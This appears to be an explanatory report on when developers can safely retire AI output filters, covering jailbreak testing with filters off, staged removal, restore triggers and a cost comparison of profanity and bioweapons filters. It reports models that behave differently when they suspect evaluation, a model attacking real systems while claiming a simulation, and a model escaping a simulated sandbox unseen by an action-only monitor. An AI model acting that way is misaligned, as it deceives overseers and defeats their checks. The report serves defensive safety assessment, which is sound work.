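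*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two arguments a developer can make about misuse. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, in which case a filter has little to prevent, or that the model has the capability but the developer's measures contain it. The paper classes training a model to refuse as containment. A developer who retires a filter because the model has learned to refuse is therefore still relying on containment, and still has to show that the refusals hold up under attack.

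### Attacking the system with the filter off

Filter logs and replayed conversations can't show how people will behave once the filter is gone, because they come from people who were facing it. Some of them gave up after a block or two, and others disguised their requests in ways that also made the answers less useful. Without the filter, they can put all their effort into getting past the model. Successful jailbreaks also spread, so both the number of attempts and the share that succeed may rise.

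Skilled testers therefore have to attack the system with the filter off. Such testing is standard in the published guidance, and Clymer and colleagues describe it in detail. Experts write requests that represent the real paths to harm. Testers then try to get useful answers to them, and a grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unguarded model would give. The results are plotted as a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent. The testers should be more skilled on average than the people the developer is worried about, with comparable resources and a good reason to try hard.

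The developer lets testers continue during the main test when they would normally be banned, since bans would leave too little data. It records when each ban would have happened and adds the delay the ban would have caused. A separate team works out how long it takes to get around a ban.

Clymer and colleagues then ask whether the effort would deter people. Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, with and without the assistant, and how much time novices are willing to spend.

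To decide whether a filter can be retired, testers would use this method twice, once with the filter on and once with it off. This is a small extension of the published version. Each setup needs its own attackers, who should be free to adapt to it. Suppose the answers would save a novice 60 hours of work. With the filter on, testers need 80 hours to get those answers, so the assistant isn't worth attacking. With the filter off, they need 5 hours. The filter then provides nearly all the protection, even if its log contains no unique catches because nobody had seriously tried to get past the safeguards.

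An afternoon of failed attempts to break an unfiltered model is weak evidence that it will resist attack, because even a well-guarded system can take experts several hours to break. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They could still get past every system they tested.

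### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness of attack tests is that the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires the developer to claim explicitly that the model's behavior in the evaluation is representative of its behavior in use, and that claim became harder to defend in 2026.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned on December 2 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release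 test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little or nothing about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

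A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. The model may refuse more carefully than it would in ordinary use, which would make an unfiltered model look too safe. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may also be more reckless, as Claude models were when they broke into real systems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied another incident, which occurred during AISI's own testing. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

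A failure with the filter off counts against retiring it, whether or not the model suspected a test. A clean result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. If in 96% of runs the model considers that it might be in a test, then 300,000 clean attempts may mostly show how it behaves when it suspects one. Neither the rule of three nor a larger sample can correct for that.

Models are less likely to take real conversations for tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every kind of traditional test. This is a good reason to give a filter's log and replayed traffic more weight than written test prompts, at least for common failures. However, models newer than GPT-5.2 may pick up on subtler cues.

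A developer can also measure the gap between test and live failure rates while an output filter is still running. The developer takes a random sample of live requests and works out how often the model failed on them, using the filter's log and a review of the outputs it passed. The developer then puts the same requests through the test setup. If the model fails less often there, the test understates its live failure rate. The sample has to include requests the model handled well. The model's answers vary, so if the developer replayed only the failures, some would come out better the second time by chance.

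A developer who retires a blocking filter will probably rely on a monitor to detect misbehavior. 凤凰网科技 reports an AISI test in which models tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. Of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But a developer should expect a monitor that reads only actions to miss more than it did a year ago.

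### The order of removal

If the counts and the attack tests both come out well, the developer should still remove the filter gradually. The guides don't specify an order for doing this. One sensible sequence is to start with shadow running, then remove the filter for small groups of users, and then widen those groups.

During shadow running, the filter logs harmful answers but doesn't block them. The developer can compare the monthly number of harmful answers with a forecast, which is the number that only the filter caught each month before. If the forecast was 20 and the result is 60, people have probably noticed that the blocks have stopped and started trying harder. Those 60 answers reach users, so shadow running is suitable only for harms the company can tolerate and remedy. For worse harms, the developer can use only offline replay and hired attackers.

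Assigning a small share of users at random to have no filter gives the fairest comparison, because the two groups differ only by chance. The developer should assign whole accounts rather than single messages, so that users can't get a blocked request past the filter by resending it. A determined attacker can still open more accounts. If 1% of accounts have no filter, someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of having at least one without it. Evidence also accumulates slowly in a small group. If a service receives 50 million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a 1% group produces only 500 harmful requests a day. Collecting 300,000 would take 600 days, by which time the company will have replaced the model.

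Each new model therefore needs its own regression tests. AISI recommends that developers regularly reassess their safeguards, because new jailbreaks can weaken protection that was good enough at launch. Reassessing at every model update is this report's inference, based on evidence that updates break cases the old model handled correctly. The most useful test set is the past cases that only the filter caught, provided nobody has trained the model on them. The developer should also replay recent traffic through the new model, score the answers offline with the retired filter, and run a fresh round of attacks.

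The developer also has to decide in advance what will bring the filter back. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that acts before the estimated risk passes the limit. It has one month to make the correction, a figure they call arbitrary, and it forecasts the risk a month ahead, including the worst case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. A company that retires a filter would likewise set the trigger well below the level of harm it would accept. Suppose the filter's shadow log averages two harmful answers a week. A week with seven or more would happen by chance only about once in four years, so seven is a reasonable trigger. Other triggers could be a jailbreak shared online or the product's launch in a new language.

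A trigger for switching the filter back on is only useful if the filter still works. The developer should keep the filter installed and updated, and occasionally practice restoring it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case involving access to a whole model. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It used those failures to write new tests, improved the model's training, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control. It restored limited access only after making these changes. The pause was possible because people were watching for problems the tests didn't cover and someone was able to stop the deployment.

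A retired filter should have one named owner. AISI's summary of its principles doesn't include this, but the American rule for chemical plants requires companies to specify who may authorize a change. The owner should receive the shadow log and the regression results, and should be free to switch the filter back on without asking the team that saves money by leaving it off. AISI does recommend giving the justification to outsiders for critique and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary. Both would be valuable here because the company has a financial interest in concluding that the filter is unnecessary.

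### Two filters with the same test results

How much evidence is enough depends mostly on how bad a failure would be. Suppose a company runs two filters on a chatbot. One blocks swearing, and the other blocks help with biological weapons. With each filter off, the company puts 300,000 independent attempts to the model, and finds no answer that the filter would have needed to stop. The harm figures below are invented, like everything else in the example:

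| | Profanity filter | Biological-weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with filter off | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Unique catches | 0 | 0 |
| Attempts expected per year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Upper limit on added harmful answers per year | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of filter per year | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Average harm per answer | $10 | $100,000 |
| Upper limit on added harm per year | $100 | $1 million |

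The estimate of $100,000 in harm per detailed answer assumes that one such answer in 100,000 leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. On these numbers, the company spends $200,000 a year to prevent at most $100 of harm from swearing, and should retire that filter. The biological filter might prevent $1 million of harm, so the test doesn't justify removing it.

The company tested the profanity filter far more than it needed to. That filter would have to prevent 20,000 swearing answers a year to pay for itself, which is 2% of attempts. By the rule of three, 150 clean attempts are enough to exclude a rate that high. The biological filter breaks even at two answers a year, and excluding that rate takes 1.5 million clean attempts. This assumes that one answer in 100,000 leads to an attack. If one in 1,000 did, it would take 150 million clean attempts, and nobody knows which attack rate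 is closer to the truth.

The 300,000 attempts are also better evidence about swearing than about weapons. It hardly matters if people find new ways to make a chatbot swear once the filter is gone, because swearing does little harm. With weapons, the people who adapt are the main concern. One universal jailbreak could raise the failure rate from nearly zero to nearly 100% for everyone who has it, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier attempts.

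The company can remove the profanity filter in stages. It runs the filter in shadow for a month, so that the filter still flags answers but no longer blocks them, then removes it for 1% of accounts and later for 10%, monitoring complaints throughout. If removing it was a mistake, some users see bad language for a few days before the company switches the filter back on. The company can't responsibly try even the first stage with the biological filter, because users would receive the answers it was meant to block. An attack might come months later, with nothing to connect it to the chatbot, and restoring the filter wouldn't undo what people had already learned.

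The result can also depend on the setting. In a reading app for young children, the company might lose its contracts with schools if the chatbot swore, and the $10 in the table would be far too low. A small model that sorts customer emails might not need the biological filter if capability tests show that it has no dangerous knowledge and it has no search tool for finding any. On the main chatbot, the company could still use its test data to look for a filter that costs less to run, and keep the old one blocking until hired attackers have failed to get past the replacement.
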